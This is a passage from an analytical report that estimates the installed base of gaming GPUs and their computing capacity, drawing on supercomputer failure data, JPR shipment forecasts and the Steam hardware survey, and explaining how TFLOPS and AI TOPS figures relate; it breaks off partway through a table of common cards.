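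Even the peak at 3.5 years is weak evidence about normal ageing, because it mostly reflects one bad component. Wang, Oral and colleagues report in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that GPU failures increased in late 2015, peaked in 2016 and ended in early 2017, and that most of them came from a manufacturing defect. Silver sulfide formed on an unsuitable resistor and broke the circuit, which could happen even if the GPU was switched on but idle. Titan had been running for about three and a half years by mid-2016, which matches the peak in the lifetimes.

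An estimate for gaming cards should therefore not reuse the Titan curves. Min and colleagues found that a Weibull model fitted the failures slightly better than the main alternative, but the curves for the main groups of failures have shape parameters (k) of about 5 and 7. They are much steeper than a curve with k = 2 because so many GPUs failed at a similar age.

Titan's GPUs were also switched on almost continuously, while a card that runs for two hours a day at home accumulates only a twelfth as many hours. But home computers are prone to dust, poor airflow and repeated heating and cooling, and it isn't clear how these differences balance out. The finding that a GPU can often run for six years or more still applies, so failure alone is unlikely to produce a mean lifetime as short as three years.

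Titan was also scrapped while it still worked. According to Wang and colleagues, it was still the 12th-fastest supercomputer in the world when it was retired. In HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019), a laboratory representative explained that the laboratory was recycling it instead of donating parts of it to universities because even a fragment wasn't worth the cost of powering and cooling. Running costs matter less to gamers, since a single card used in the evenings costs little to run. They are more likely to replace a card because it is too slow for new games, and someone else may then buy it.

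### Evidence from shops, households and players

Retailers and computer builders see many more gaming cards than any laboratory, but mostly during the warranty period. Their failure rates can show whether a model is unreliable when new, but not how many cards are still in use after six or nine years. Shop returns also include working cards that the buyer didn't want.

Research on electronic waste comes closer to measuring the lifetime needed here, because it looks at how long households keep whole computers. This suits gaming laptops better than desktop cards, since a desktop owner can replace the card twice in the life of one computer or move it to the next one. The age of discarded computers also gives a biased estimate of lifetime when sales have been changing. After years of growth, recent models are overrepresented among the discards, which makes the typical lifetime look too short.

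A third kind of evidence is the decline of an old model in the monthly hardware survey run by Steam, the largest store for PC games. Nvidia's GTX 1060, a popular card launched in 2016, is a natural choice. Estimating its survival curve means multiplying its percentage share by the number of Steam users at each date, because that number has changed.

Suppose a model falls from 10% of 100 million users to 4% of 125 million over four years. The number of users with that card has fallen from 10 million to 5 million, so half the cards have survived, not 40%. If they were on average three years old at the start, a Weibull curve with k = 2 would need a mean lifetime of 6.7 years to lose half of them in the next four. (The cards that left before the age of three have to be included in the mean, which is why the curve is needed.)

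The starting date should be after the model has stopped selling, because new sales hide the losses. The result also depends on the survey, whose participants may not represent all users. A card that moves to a computer without Steam looks the same in the survey as one that has been thrown away.

### Why the stock equals yearly shipments times mean lifetime

If suppliers ship N cards every year, and S(t) is the fraction still in use after t years, the number in use is N × S(0.5) for the latest cohort, plus N × S(1.5) for the one before, and so on. The total is N times the sum of the surviving fractions. That sum is close to the area under the survival curve, which equals the mean lifetime, so the number of cards in use is about N times the mean lifetime in years.

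Counting card-years gives the same result. If 45 million cards ship each year and last five years on average, each year's shipments will eventually provide 225 million card-years of use. In a steady state, card-years are used up as fast as new shipments supply them. Each card in use accounts for one card-year per year, so 225 million cards must be in use. The total is the same whether every card lasts exactly five years or half last two years and half last eight.

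The rule fails when shipments change, and the direction of the error depends on which year's shipments are used. For example, the forecast of 183 million desktop cards in use by 2029 implies a lifetime of about four years at the 2025 shipment rate. But Peddie also expected shipments to fall by an average of 3.3% a year from their 2024 level, which would put them at about 29 million in 2029. At that rate, the implied lifetime is 6.2 years. Neither lifetime is right, because the cards in use in 2029 would have shipped over several years at different rates.

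A better method is to add up shipments backward from the final year until the total reaches the forecast. Reaching the forecast of 183 million takes almost exactly five years of shipments, from 2025 to 2029.

### The lifetimes implied by JPR's forecasts

JPR forecast the installed base of desktop cards in eight consecutive quarterly releases. The last column of the table is inferred by adding up the years in this way. JPR doesn't publish the lifetimes it uses.

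| Forecast made | Cards in use, millions | By | Forecast yearly change in shipments | Implied lifetime, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 119 | 2028 | −6.0% | 4.0 |
| March 2025 | 119 | 2028 | −4.3% | 3.8 |
| June 2025 | 130 | 2028 | −10.3% | 4.7 |
| September 2025 | 163 | 2028 | −5.4% | 5.2 |
| December 2025 | 152 | 2029 | −0.7% | 4.1 |
| March 2026 | 172 | 2028 | −5.9% | 4.9 |
| June 2026 | 183 | 2029 | −3.3% | 5.0 |
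| September 2026 | 193 | 2030 | −2.5% | 4.7 |

The yearly changes start from 2024, except in the last row, where they start from 2025. The calculation assumes that shipments change by the same percentage each year. From December 2025 on, it also uses the actual shipments for 2025, which were far above the forecast trend. JPR's own forecast may change less evenly from year to year, so the first decimal isn't reliable.

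All eight lifetimes are between about four and five years, but they change too much from one quarter to the next to reflect real changes in how long cards last. Jon Peddie Research's *PC AIB Shipments Follow Seasonality, Show Nominal Increase for Q4’24* (2025), which despite its title covers the first quarter of 2025, forecast an installed base of 130 million cards by 2028. Three months later, Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025) raised that forecast to 163 million. Its higher shipment forecast added only about 15 million cards over 2025–28, less than half of the increase. A few months earlier, Peddie (2025), in *PC AIB shipments follow seasonality, show nominal increase for Q4’24*, had made the expected fall in shipments less steep but left the installed base unchanged at 119 million.

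Some of JPR's forecasts may not use a survival curve. In the December 2024 forecast, the installed base was 119 million, and expected shipments for 2025 to 2028 added up to 119.2 million. The June 2026 forecast base also matches the sum of expected shipments for 2025 to 2029, about 183 million. The March 2026 forecast matches a five-year sum too if its end date is 2029, as in the headline, rather than 2028, as in the text. Counting every card shipped in the last four or five years, and no older ones, would give these results. The other five forecasts fit this pattern less well, but the matches are a good reason not to treat JPR's numbers as independent evidence of how long cards last.

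A mean lifetime of five years is still a reasonable starting point for desktop cards, with a range of four to seven. The lower end is close to the shortest lifetimes in the table. The upper end is further from five because GPUs can run for much longer than that, and resale keeps many in use after their first owner upgrades.

### Why the forecast base grew while shipments were expected to fall

Between December 2024 and September 2026, JPR raised its forecast from 119 million to 193 million cards, although every release predicted falling shipments. Most of the increase comes from a higher starting level. The December 2024 forecast implied that about 33 million cards would ship in 2025, but 44.8 million did. If shipments fall 2.5% a year from that level, they will be 39 million in 2030, well above the 27 million that the earlier forecast implied for 2028.

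Counting only cards shipped in the four years before each end date separates the effect of higher shipments from any change in lifetimes. That gives 119 million for the older forecast and 164 million for the newer one, so higher shipments account for about 45 million of the increase. The other 29 million are older cards, so the newer forecast must be based on longer lifetimes.

There is some reason to expect cards to stay in use longer. In *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*, Peddie said that customers were putting off replacing their computers and graphics cards because of high prices and tariffs. But shipments rose over the first three quarters of 2026, so the delay was either smaller than he thought or outweighed by people buying early.

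The number of cards in use can grow even as annual shipments fall, as long as more cards enter use than leave it. With a lifetime of 4.7 years, about 183 million desktop cards would be in use at the end of 2026. Under the September forecast, about 41 million cards would then enter use each year until 2030. Only about 38 million a year would leave, because many of those would date from 2022 to 2024, when fewer cards shipped.

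JPR's September forecast of 193 million cards in use is already out of date. In November 2026 Peddie forecast that shipments would fall by 9.1% a year, to 33.6 million in 2028, whereas the September forecast implied 41.5 million. The free release no longer included a forecast of the installed base, but if shipments kept falling at the new rate until 2030, the same 4.7-year lifetime would give about 156 million cards in use, 37 million fewer than the September forecast.

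## Counting from the user side with the Steam survey

Another way to estimate the number of cards in use is to start from their users. Valve, which owns Steam, publishes a monthly survey of its users' hardware. Multiplying a card's share of the surveyed computers by the total number of computers that run Steam gives the number of those cards in use, without requiring a guess about how long cards last. Valve publishes the shares but not the total number of computers.

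### How the survey works

The survey began in March 2004, according to Valve. Valve (2010) described it as optional and anonymous. Steam asks randomly selected users to take part. If they accept, it reads and uploads their computer's specifications, so the results don't depend on people knowing which card they own.

The survey counts computers, not people. Its software is meant to count each system only once a year, according to a notice from Valve that Satoru (2018) reproduced in full in *Steam Hardware Survey Fix*.

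Valve publishes percentages but not the number of responses. Dow, in *Surprise! Steam says more gamers use Nvidia than AMD*, points out that the sample could in principle be as small as 10 users, though he thinks it is probably in the millions. In 2013 the blogger Cheese, in *Cheese talks to himself (about the Steam Hardware & Software Survey)*, estimated the survey's margin of error. He assumed that Steam asked a twelfth of its 54 million active users each month and that half of them accepted, which gives 2.25 million responses. The margin of error would then be at most 0.065 percentage points, and 0.025 points for a card with a share of about 3.7%.

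Random error is therefore minor if the sample is anywhere near that size. The larger risk is that people who answer the survey differ from those who don't, and a bigger sample doesn't reduce the resulting bias.

To count discrete GPUs, an estimator also needs to exclude the integrated GPUs in the survey's list of graphics chips. These account for nearly all of Intel's share. TweakTown's *AMD's Radeon GPU market share is only 8% according to Steam* attributed all of Intel's 5.2% in February 2025 to them. Many recent laptop GPUs have their own entries, so the estimator can separate them from desktop cards by model name.

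The survey counts one GPU per computer, which matters for gaming laptops that have both an integrated and a discrete GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Valve says it misreported VRAM capacity on some graphics cards* reports that since early 2026 the survey has recorded whichever GPU has the most memory, which should normally be the discrete one. A second discrete card in the same computer is not counted.

Valve groups the less common models under "Other". An anonymous spreadsheet, *Steam GPU by usage %* (2024), put this group at more than 10% of GPUs in May 2024, so adding up the named models can miss a lot of hardware. Valve doesn't state how common a card must be to get its own entry. AMD's RX 9070 XT went on sale in March 2025 but took a long time to appear in the survey (Tom's Hardware, *Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey*), so a card can be in use without being listed.

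### The November 2026 results and their two denominators

Nvidia's RTX 5070, a midrange desktop card from the current generation, was the most common GPU in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*. It was in 3.68% of the surveyed systems, just ahead of the RTX 3060, which is two generations older, at 3.57%. With shares this small, no single card can represent the whole installed base.

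Reports of the October figures conflict. TechPowerUp reports that the RTX 5070 rose 0.12 points in November, which implies a share of 3.56% in October. But Schroth (2026), in *The October Steam Survey Calls It a Tie*, put both cards at 3.78% that month, while Lilly (2026), in *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal*, reported that the RTX 3060 had retaken first place.

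Valve publishes two tables, one for all surveyed systems and one for "PC" graphics cards. *GeForce RTX 5070 ist wieder beliebteste Steam-GPU* (Schräer, 2026) gives November figures from both.

| | All systems | PC table | PC table ÷ all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070, October | 3.56% | 3.78% | 1.06 |
| RTX 5070, November | 3.68% | 3.91% | 1.06 |
| RTX 3060, November | 3.57% | 3.74% | 1.05 |

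The PC table probably covers only computers that run Windows. These made up 93.57% of systems in November, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). If only Windows users had a card, its share would be 1/0.9357, or 1.07, times as high in a Windows-only table as in the table for all systems. The ratio would be a little lower for cards that some Linux users also have. The figures above fit if about 0.5% of Linux systems have an RTX 5070 and about 1.7% have an RTX 3060. This would also explain why the two cards tied in one table while the RTX 3060 narrowly led in the other.

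Valve has also published lists with other denominators. To compare cards in early 2023, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 4090 Appears on Latest Steam Hardware Survey* took the list for DirectX 12, Microsoft's graphics software for Windows, and rescaled it to add up to 100%. According to the article, the percentages in the list for Vulkan, a rival to DirectX, were about twice as high. Multiplying a share from the Vulkan list by the number of Steam users would therefore give about twice as many cards.

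Confusing the two main tables is a much smaller mistake. Multiplying the total number of Steam systems by 3.91% instead of 3.68% overstates the number of RTX 5070s by 6%.

### How many people use Steam

Valve's last worldwide figure is an average of 132 million monthly active users (MAU) in 2021. Simon Carless, who runs the analysis firm GameDiscoverCo, makes a newer estimate in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*. He starts with the 31.1 million monthly users in the European Union that Valve reported for the second half of 2025, a figure it must publish under European law.

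Steam also publishes a map of where its download traffic goes. In one week in mid-2026, Europe received 19.2% of the total. Carless subtracted 2.7% for the UK, 0.3% for Norway and a guess of 0.5% for the other European countries outside the EU, which leaves 15.7%. If the EU has the same share of users as of traffic, the world total is

31.1 million ÷ 0.157 = 198 million.

The guess of 0.5% has little effect on the total, which would be 212 million if the figure were 1.5%. The assumption about traffic matters more. It holds only if the average user in the EU downloads as much as the average user elsewhere, and people with slow or expensive connections may install fewer large games. If EU users download 20% more than the world average, the total would be 238 million, and if they download 20% less, it would be 158 million. Carless acknowledges that extrapolating from traffic is not fully reliable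 because broadband speeds differ.

He also checked the result against the number of accounts online at the same time, which rose from about 25 million in 2021 to about 40 million in late 2025. If monthly users grew at the same rate, they rose from 132 million to about 210 million. This check doesn't use European traffic, so the agreement is encouraging, but it assumes that people leave Steam open as much as they did in 2021. TechSpot reports that Steam has passed 200 million users, but that figure comes from Carless, so it isn't further confirmation.

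The number has probably grown since late 2025. GamesMarket's *Average cut for all non-Valve games sold on Steam in 2025* quotes Valve as saying that peak concurrent users have risen by about 3.4 million a year, to 42 million. That is about 8% growth a year, which would bring 198 million to about 214 million by late 2026. The difference is well within the method's uncertainty, so 198 million is good enough for the calculations here.

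If each account has one computer, 3.68% of 198 million is 7.3 million RTX 5070s. Applying the current share to the outdated 2021 user count would give only 4.9 million, a third fewer.

JPR's shipment figures don't show which estimate is right. About 71 million desktop cards shipped between April 2025, soon after the RTX 5070 went on sale, and September 2026. The RTX 5070 would be 10% of those under one estimate and 7% under the other, and either share is plausible for the most popular card.

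### From accounts to graphics cards

The survey gives shares of computers, but the 198 million are accounts. The full calculation is

cards = accounts × computers per account × share of computers with the card × allowance for computers without Steam.

More than half of active Steam users played on more than one device in 2025, according to figures from Valve in GameDev Reports' *Valve*, so the average account used more than 1.5 devices over the year. But someone who replaced a computer in June used two devices that year and had only one in use by December. Another person may have used a gaming PC at home and a machine in an internet café. The average for any one month must therefore be lower than for the year.

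Shared computers have the opposite effect. Dozens of customers may log in to the same café computer in a month, and siblings may each have an account on a family PC. If the average account uses 1.3 computers in a month and the average computer serves 1.2 accounts, there are 1.3 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.1, computers per account. Both inputs are guesses, and the true ratio could be below one.

The next step is to estimate the share of computers that have a discrete GPU. An undated Generación Xbox article on one month's survey put Nvidia at over 73% of GPUs, AMD at 17.8% and Intel at 7.8%. Nvidia's are nearly all discrete, Intel's are nearly all integrated, and AMD's are a mixture, so the discrete share must be between about 73% and 91%. If half of AMD's GPUs are discrete, the share is about 82%, which can reasonably be rounded to 80%.

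Computers that never run Steam are the hardest to allow for. Microsoft's *Information on Average Monthly Active Recipients of Service in the European Union* gives about 3 million monthly EU users for its PC games store in late 2025, a tenth of Steam's EU number, and many of them probably use Steam as well. Dow also mentions players who use the platforms of Ubisoft, Electronic Arts and Blizzard. Other people bought a graphics card for video editing and don't play games. The middle estimate below adds 25% to cover these computers, based on judgement rather than measurement.

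| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly active accounts, millions | 160 | 198 | 240 |
| Computers per account | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share with a discrete GPU | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Allowance for computers without Steam | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Discrete GPUs in use, millions | 119 | 218 | 371 |

The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, a more realistic range is 160 to 290 million. The shipment figures suggest a total near the top of this range. A 4.7-year lifetime implies 183 million desktop cards. Subtracting a tenth for workstation boards and adding 25 million laptops a year with the same lifetime gives about 280 million. Either many discrete GPUs are in computers that never run Steam, or they go out of use sooner than JPR's forecasts imply.

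Recent cards allow a test that depends much less on lifetimes, because nearly all of them are still in use. *8月Steam硬件调查* (吕, 2026) put Nvidia's and AMD's current generations at a combined 20.36% in August 2026, which is 40 million GPUs at one computer per account. About 59 million desktop cards and 31 million laptop GPUs shipped between April 2025 and June 2026, or roughly 85 million after removing workstation boards. Without correction, fewer than half of the GPUs shipped in that period would be current models in use on Steam.

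Some of the rest were older models that were still on sale, and some were waiting in warehouses. Multiplying the 40 million by 1.1 and 1.25, as in the middle column, gives 55 million, or about two-thirds of shipments. This seems more plausible, though the number of older models shipped isn't public. The same multipliers raise the number of RTX 5070s from 7.3 to 10 million. That may be too high, since people buy this card mostly for games and most of its owners probably use Steam.

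### Months when the survey went wrong

The survey has counted the wrong computers several times. In one case, a bug limited it to computers that had already taken part. Valve found the bug in March 2012, according to a notice that Cheese quotes. Until then, the survey made users' hardware look older than it was.

The next major error lasted from August 2017 to April 2018. As Steam became more popular in Asian internet cafés, Windows 7, quad-core processors and Simplified Chinese became much more common in the survey. Valve found that it was counting customers repeatedly because of how many cafés manage their machines. Satoru suspected that the cafés regularly wipe their computers, so each one looks new to Steam when the next customer sits down.

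PC Gamer's *Valve fixes Steam Hardware Survey, Windows 10 is back on top* reports that Windows 7 fell from 57% to 36% in the first corrected results, while Windows 10 rose from 36% to 53%. The graphics card shares from the uncorrected months are also unreliable, because Valve's notice lists GPUs among the affected statistics.

In the March 2023 Steam survey, the share of users with Simplified Chinese as their language rose by 25.35 percentage points to 51.63%. GamingOnLinux waited for a correction before publishing *The latest Steam Survey had a huge surge of Simplified Chinese* (2023), but Valve left the results as they were.

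The February 2026 results were even stranger. Club386's *Valve’s latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack* reports that Simplified Chinese's share rose by 30.74 percentage points and the RTX 5070's by 6.55, compared with a gain of only 0.45 for the card in the previous survey. The card's share spiked again in September, reaching 5.86% according to Murtaza (2026) in *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam*. Judd (2026) notes in *Steam Hardware Survey* that the October results reversed many of September's changes.

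In the January 2026 survey results, the share of cards with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory rose 5.85 percentage points, while the shares with 8 and 12 gigabytes fell. Valve admitted in February that the survey had misreported the memory of some cards but, according to Tom's Hardware, didn't say which figures were wrong.

The fix may not have solved the problem. In November, the share of cards with 16 gigabytes fell by 9.28 points, while the shares with 8 and 12 gigabytes each rose by about 8 points. The list of models showed no such change. Users can't have swapped that many cards in a month, so TechPowerUp suspects another reporting error. Anyone estimating memory should use each model's specifications instead of the survey's memory table.

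### How to detect a bad month and smooth over it

The survey's language table is the best place to look for errors. A sudden jump in Simplified Chinese accompanied the errors of 2017–18 and the surges of March 2023, February 2026 and September 2026. Analysts can also use the table to calculate roughly what happened.

Suppose that a group of extra responses joins an otherwise normal survey, and that everyone in the group uses Simplified Chinese. If L₀ is the language's normal share and L₁ its share in the odd month, the extra group makes up a fraction x of all responses:

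x = (L₁ − L₀) ÷ (1 − L₀)

For March 2023, L₀ is 26.28% and L₁ is 51.63%, so x is 34%. If nobody in the extra group used Linux, the Linux share should have fallen from 1.27% to 66% of that, or 0.83%. The survey reported 0.84%, so the share fell because the extra responses diluted it, not because Linux users left Steam.

The same calculation shows that about 96% of the extra group used Windows 10, compared with 62% of all users a month earlier. Such uniformity in a third of all responses suggests that many of them came from internet cafés, which tend to buy and set up their machines in bulk.

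The February 2026 surge looks similar. If Simplified Chinese normally makes up about 25% of responses, the extra group made up about 41%. To raise the RTX 5070's overall share by 6.55 points, the card would have had to be 16 points more common in that group than among other users. Ordinary players in any country seem unlikely to favour one card so strongly, but a few large café chains could.

The survey's share of Chinese users seems more accurate in the usual months than in the odd ones. Carless estimated from traffic that Steam has 48 million monthly users in China, which is 24% of his total. That is close to the survey's 26% share for Simplified Chinese before the 2023 surge, and much lower than the 52% during it.

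A large rise in one card's share is also suspicious if it disappears a month later. The RTX 5070 went from 3.77% in August 2026 to 5.86% in September. With a random sample, chance would rarely produce a jump that large unless only several hundred people had answered. Purchases couldn't explain it either, since 2.09% of 198 million is 4.1 million cards, about a third of all the desktop cards that ship in a quarter.

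This method can identify a bad month but can't correct its figures, because no one knows which cards the extra group had, so it is better to leave that month out. The simplest safeguard is to take the median of several months from the same table. In the PC table, the RTX 5070's share was 3.78% in October and 3.91% in November, and the August figure seems to come from the same table. With September included, the four-month average is 4.33%, but the median is 3.85%. At 198 million computers, using the average would overcount the cards by about a million.

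A median over a long period is less suitable for a new card because it lags behind the card's rising share. For the RTX 5070, it is reasonable to use the November result directly. Schroth (2026) found in *November Steam Survey* that the language mix couldn't explain the card's lead this time, and TechPowerUp reports that Simplified Chinese fell by only 0.08 points.

Smoothing can't remove a bias that is present every month. According to Hexus, AMD executive Scott Herkelman argued that internet cafés still distorted the survey after the 2018 fix and that the survey understated AMD's share. AMD has an interest in saying so, but Herkelman also fairly pointed out that Valve collects the data to show developers general trends, not to measure market share.

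### Why Steam shows fewer high-end cards than JPR

JPR has compared the desktop cards in the Steam survey with the cards suppliers ship. JPR's Dow gives figures for six quarters, from the start of 2022 to the middle of 2023. The last column below shows the average of the shipment figures after removing workstation boards.

| Segment | Steam users | Shipments | Shipments without workstation boards |
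|---|---|---|---|
| Entry level | 44% | 14–16% | 16% |
| Midrange | 43% | 36–41% | 44% |
| High end | 14% | 34–43% | 40% |
| Workstation | | 6–11% | |

The midrange shares are almost the same, but high-end cards make up 40% of shipments and only 14% of the cards on Steam. Dow's explanation is that some cards are in the inventories of card makers, PC makers and distributors, and that many of the high-end ones go to engineers and financial managers instead of gamers.

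This is probably true of some cards, but it would have to be true of most high-end ones. Out of every 100 cards shipped, 40 were high-end. If gamers bought all of the other 60, and high-end cards made up only 14% of their purchases, then they bought just 10 high-end cards. The other 30, or three-quarters of all high-end cards, must have gone to professionals or stayed in warehouses for a year and a half.

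A simpler explanation is that Steam's survey covers cards in use, many of them several years old, while JPR counts new shipments. A card that was high-end when it was new may now be no faster than a midrange one. If card lifetimes follow a Weibull curve with a mean of five years and shipments are steady, 38% of the cards in use are less than two years old. If 40% of new cards are high-end and they lose that status after two years, 15% of the cards in use would be high-end, which is almost exactly the share in the Steam survey.

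This explanation depends on how JPR sorts the cards, which Dow doesn't describe. If a card stayed in its original segment for life, age would produce a gap only if high-end cards had been a smaller part of earlier shipments or owners retired them sooner. With fixed segments, the wave of high-end shipments in 2022 and 2023 should also have raised their share on Steam from 14% to around 20%, but JPR's figure for Steam is 14% in all six quarters. This fits a classification that moves cards down as they age, though JPR could also have sorted the Steam data once and reused the result.

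In either case, the mix of cards in use is very different from the mix of new ones. Applying JPR's shipment shares to the whole installed base would nearly triple the estimated number of high-end cards, which contribute most to the total FLOP/s.

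## Converting cards into FLOP/s

The last term in the formula, F, is the speed of one card. Makers advertise several speeds for the same card, and the highest can be 32 times the lowest. Choosing the wrong one can therefore cause a larger error than any uncertainty about shipments or lifetimes.

### Peak speed from cores and clock rate

FP32 is a format that stores each number in 32 bits, enough for about seven significant digits. A card's peak FP32 speed is

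number of cores × 2 × clock rate.

The 2 is there because in each clock cycle a core can multiply two numbers and add a third to the result, which counts as two operations. Nvidia's architecture paper, *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025), lists the RTX 5070 with 6,144 cores and a boost clock of 2.512 GHz, or 2.512 billion cycles per second. Its peak is therefore

6,144 × 2 × 2.512 billion = 30.9 trillion FLOP/s,

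usually written as 30.9 TFLOPS.

An Nvidia "core" is much simpler than a CPU core. HWCooling's *Blackwell* explains that it is one lane of a larger unit, and that the whole unit of 128 lanes is the closest thing to a true core. The RTX 5070 has 48 of these units. The formula uses the number of lanes, so entering 48 would give a speed 128 times too low.

The formula can also be used to check published figures. Nvidia's paper lists a peak FP32 speed of 34.1 TFLOPS for the RTX 3080, but the card's 8,704 cores at 1.710 GHz can reach only 29.8. The same table lists 29.8 for TF32, another number format, and the two speeds are equal for every other card in the paper. The 34.1 figure is almost certainly a mistake, about 15% too high.

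### How 105 becomes 3,352

*GeForce RTX* (Walker, 2025), Nvidia's launch presentation, listed three speeds for the RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card: 105 "shader TFLOPS", 318 "RT TFLOPS" and 3,352 "AI TOPS". The first is the FP32 speed. The second measures the units that trace rays of light in games, which can do little else, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of general computing capacity. The third, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), is the number Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page lists beside the tensor cores.

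The AI figure is exactly 32 times the FP32 figure. The architecture paper makes it possible to split this gap into five doublings.

| What changes | Inputs | Running total | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cores | 32-bit | 32-bit | 104.8 |
| Tensor cores instead | 16-bit | 32-bit | 209.5 |
| Shorter running total | 16-bit | 16-bit | 419 |
| Shorter inputs | 8-bit | 16-bit | 838 |
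| Shorter inputs again | 4-bit | 32-bit | 1,676 |
| Counting skipped zeros | 4-bit | 32-bit | 3,352 |

The first doubling comes from the tensor cores. An ordinary core works on one element at a time, while a tensor core multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third in a single instruction, according to Nvidia's developer site. This step also changes the number format, since each input has half as many bits.

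The second doubling comes from the accumulator, which holds the running total as the chip adds up the many products that form each entry in a matrix product. A 16-bit accumulator soon loses accuracy. For example, once the total reaches 2,048, adding 1 no longer changes it because the format has no room for the extra digit. Training therefore normally uses 16-bit inputs with a 32-bit accumulator.

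In every 16-bit and 8-bit comparison in the paper, gaming cards' tensor cores are half as fast with a 32-bit accumulator as with a 16-bit one. The cards' 4-bit arithmetic is not slowed this way, even though it also uses a 32-bit accumulator. Nvidia's professional cards made from the same chips run at full speed, so the limit on gaming cards is a commercial choice.

Shorter inputs account for the next two doublings. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 different values, which is too coarse for most calculations but can be enough for running a trained AI model. Nvidia gives the example of the image generator FLUX.dev, which needs more than 23 gigabytes of memory with 16-bit numbers and less than 10 with 4-bit ones.

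Nvidia gets the last doubling by counting multiplications that the chip skips. The tensor cores can skip the zeros in a matrix if two of every four numbers are zero. Most models don't have zeros in this pattern, so they don't get the speedup. Specification sheets call speeds that include the skipped multiplications "sparse" and the others "dense".

Comparing the highest advertised speeds of two generations is especially misleading, because each generation tends to add a shorter number format. The paper's highest figure for the older RTX 4090 is 1,321, which uses 8-bit inputs and counts skipped zeros. The RTX 5090's highest figure is 2.5 times that, but the card is only 1.27 times as fast in any floating-point format that both cards support.

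Claims about game performance can differ even more from a card's arithmetic speed. Walker's slides presented the RTX 5070 with DLSS 4, Nvidia's software for generating extra frames, as twice as fast as the RTX 4070, but its FP32 speed is 6% higher.

### Which speeds to report

An estimate should report two totals side by side, one for peak FP32 and one for dense 16-bit tensor throughput with a 32-bit accumulator.

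FP32 is better for comparing different years because every card in use supports it, including those without tensor cores. It also suits graphics and much scientific work. The tensor figure is more useful for estimating what the cards could do for AI and for comparing them with datacenter chips. Epoch AI uses 16-bit tensor speed to convert different AI chips into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia datacenter chip.

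The 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are useful for judging how well a particular card runs a particular model, but they are unsuitable for estimating total capacity because many of the cards in use lack one or both of the corresponding floating-point formats. The RTX 40 series has no 4-bit floating-point format, and the RTX 30 series has neither format, though it can do 8-bit integer arithmetic.

Comparisons with supercomputers need care because the usual ranking, the Top500, measures 64-bit arithmetic. According to the architecture paper, the RTX 5090's chip does this at only 1/64 of its FP32 speed, or about 1.6 TFLOPS. If all gaming cards had the same ratio, comparing their total FP32 speed with the Top500 total would overstate their relative speed by a factor of 64.

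Both recommended speeds can be calculated from the advertised one. For the RTX 50 series, dividing the AI TOPS by 32 gives the FP32 speed, and dividing by 16 gives the tensor speed. For the RTX 40 series, the divisors are 16 and 8. The recommended tensor speed is twice the FP32 speed in the RTX 30, 40 and 50 series. In the RTX 20 series it is four times the FP32 speed, because those cards have fewer ordinary cores for each unit of tensor speed.

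Nvidia's older GTX cards have no tensor cores, but their ordinary cores can multiply matrices at about the FP32 speed, so the GTX 1650 gets 3.0 TFLOPS in both columns of the table below. Entering zero for matrix multiplication would be stricter, but these cards are so slow that it would hardly change the average.

### Laptop chips with the names of desktop cards

Nvidia sells laptop GPUs under the same names as faster desktop cards. Mark Aevermann, who presented the laptops at the same Nvidia event as Walker, listed AI TOPS for four of the laptop GPUs. Dividing those figures by 32 gives the GPUs' FP32 speeds.

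| Model | Desktop, TFLOPS | Laptop, TFLOPS | Laptop ÷ desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 104.8 | 57.0 | 54% |
| RTX 5080 | 56.3 | 41.7 | 74% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 43.9 | 31.0 | 71% |
| RTX 5070 | 30.9 | 24.9 | 81% |

The laptop RTX 5090 is a different chip, with 10,496 cores instead of 21,760. Assigning it the desktop speed would nearly double its contribution.

Even the laptop speeds in this table are optimistic, because they assume a high power limit, and each manufacturer sets its own. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* puts the laptop RTX 5090 at 57 TFLOPS at 150 watts but only 44.4 at 95 watts, which is 42% of the desktop speed. The Steam survey shows a laptop GPU's model but not its power limit, so its speed is always uncertain by about the gap between those two laptop figures.

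The midpoint of Nvidia's specified range of clock rates is a sensible value to use. For the laptop RTX 4060, the range of 1.47 to 2.37 GHz gives 9.0 to 14.6 TFLOPS, with a midpoint of 11.8. The desktop version reaches 15.1 TFLOPS. The number of cores alone can be misleading, since the laptop RTX 3060 has more cores than the desktop version but usually runs slower because its clock rate is lower.

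### The most common cards and their speeds

The table lists 15 common discrete GPUs on Steam. No single month's news reports cover all of them, so the shares come from several months.

Schräer gives November 2026 shares for the RTX 5070, the RTX 3060, both versions of the RTX 4060 and AMD's RX 9070 XT. The two RTX 4060 shares come from Valve's PC table, so dividing them by 1.05 converts them to shares of all systems. Schräer (2026), in *Steam*, gives October shares for the RTX 5060 and 5060 Ti. The shares for the GTX 1650 and RTX 2060 Super are for August and are calculated from Steam's September list. September is one of the distorted months, but the list shows each card's change since August, and subtracting that change from the September share gives the August share.

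The last six shares are assumptions. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* ranked the top models in November 2025, when five of these six had shares of at least 2.24% and the RTX 4070 had slightly less. Older cards have lost share since then (the laptop RTX 4060 fell from 4.44% to about 3.4%), so 2% is a reasonable round number for each.

The speeds of the RTX 5070, 4070 and 3070 come from Nvidia's architecture paper. The others follow from the makers' specifications.

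| Model | Share of systems | Cores | Clock, GHz | FP32, TFLOPS | 16-bit tensor, TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 3.68% | 6,144 | 2.51 | 30.9 | 61.7 |
| RTX 3060 | 3.57% | 3,584 | 1.78 | 12.7 | 25.5 |
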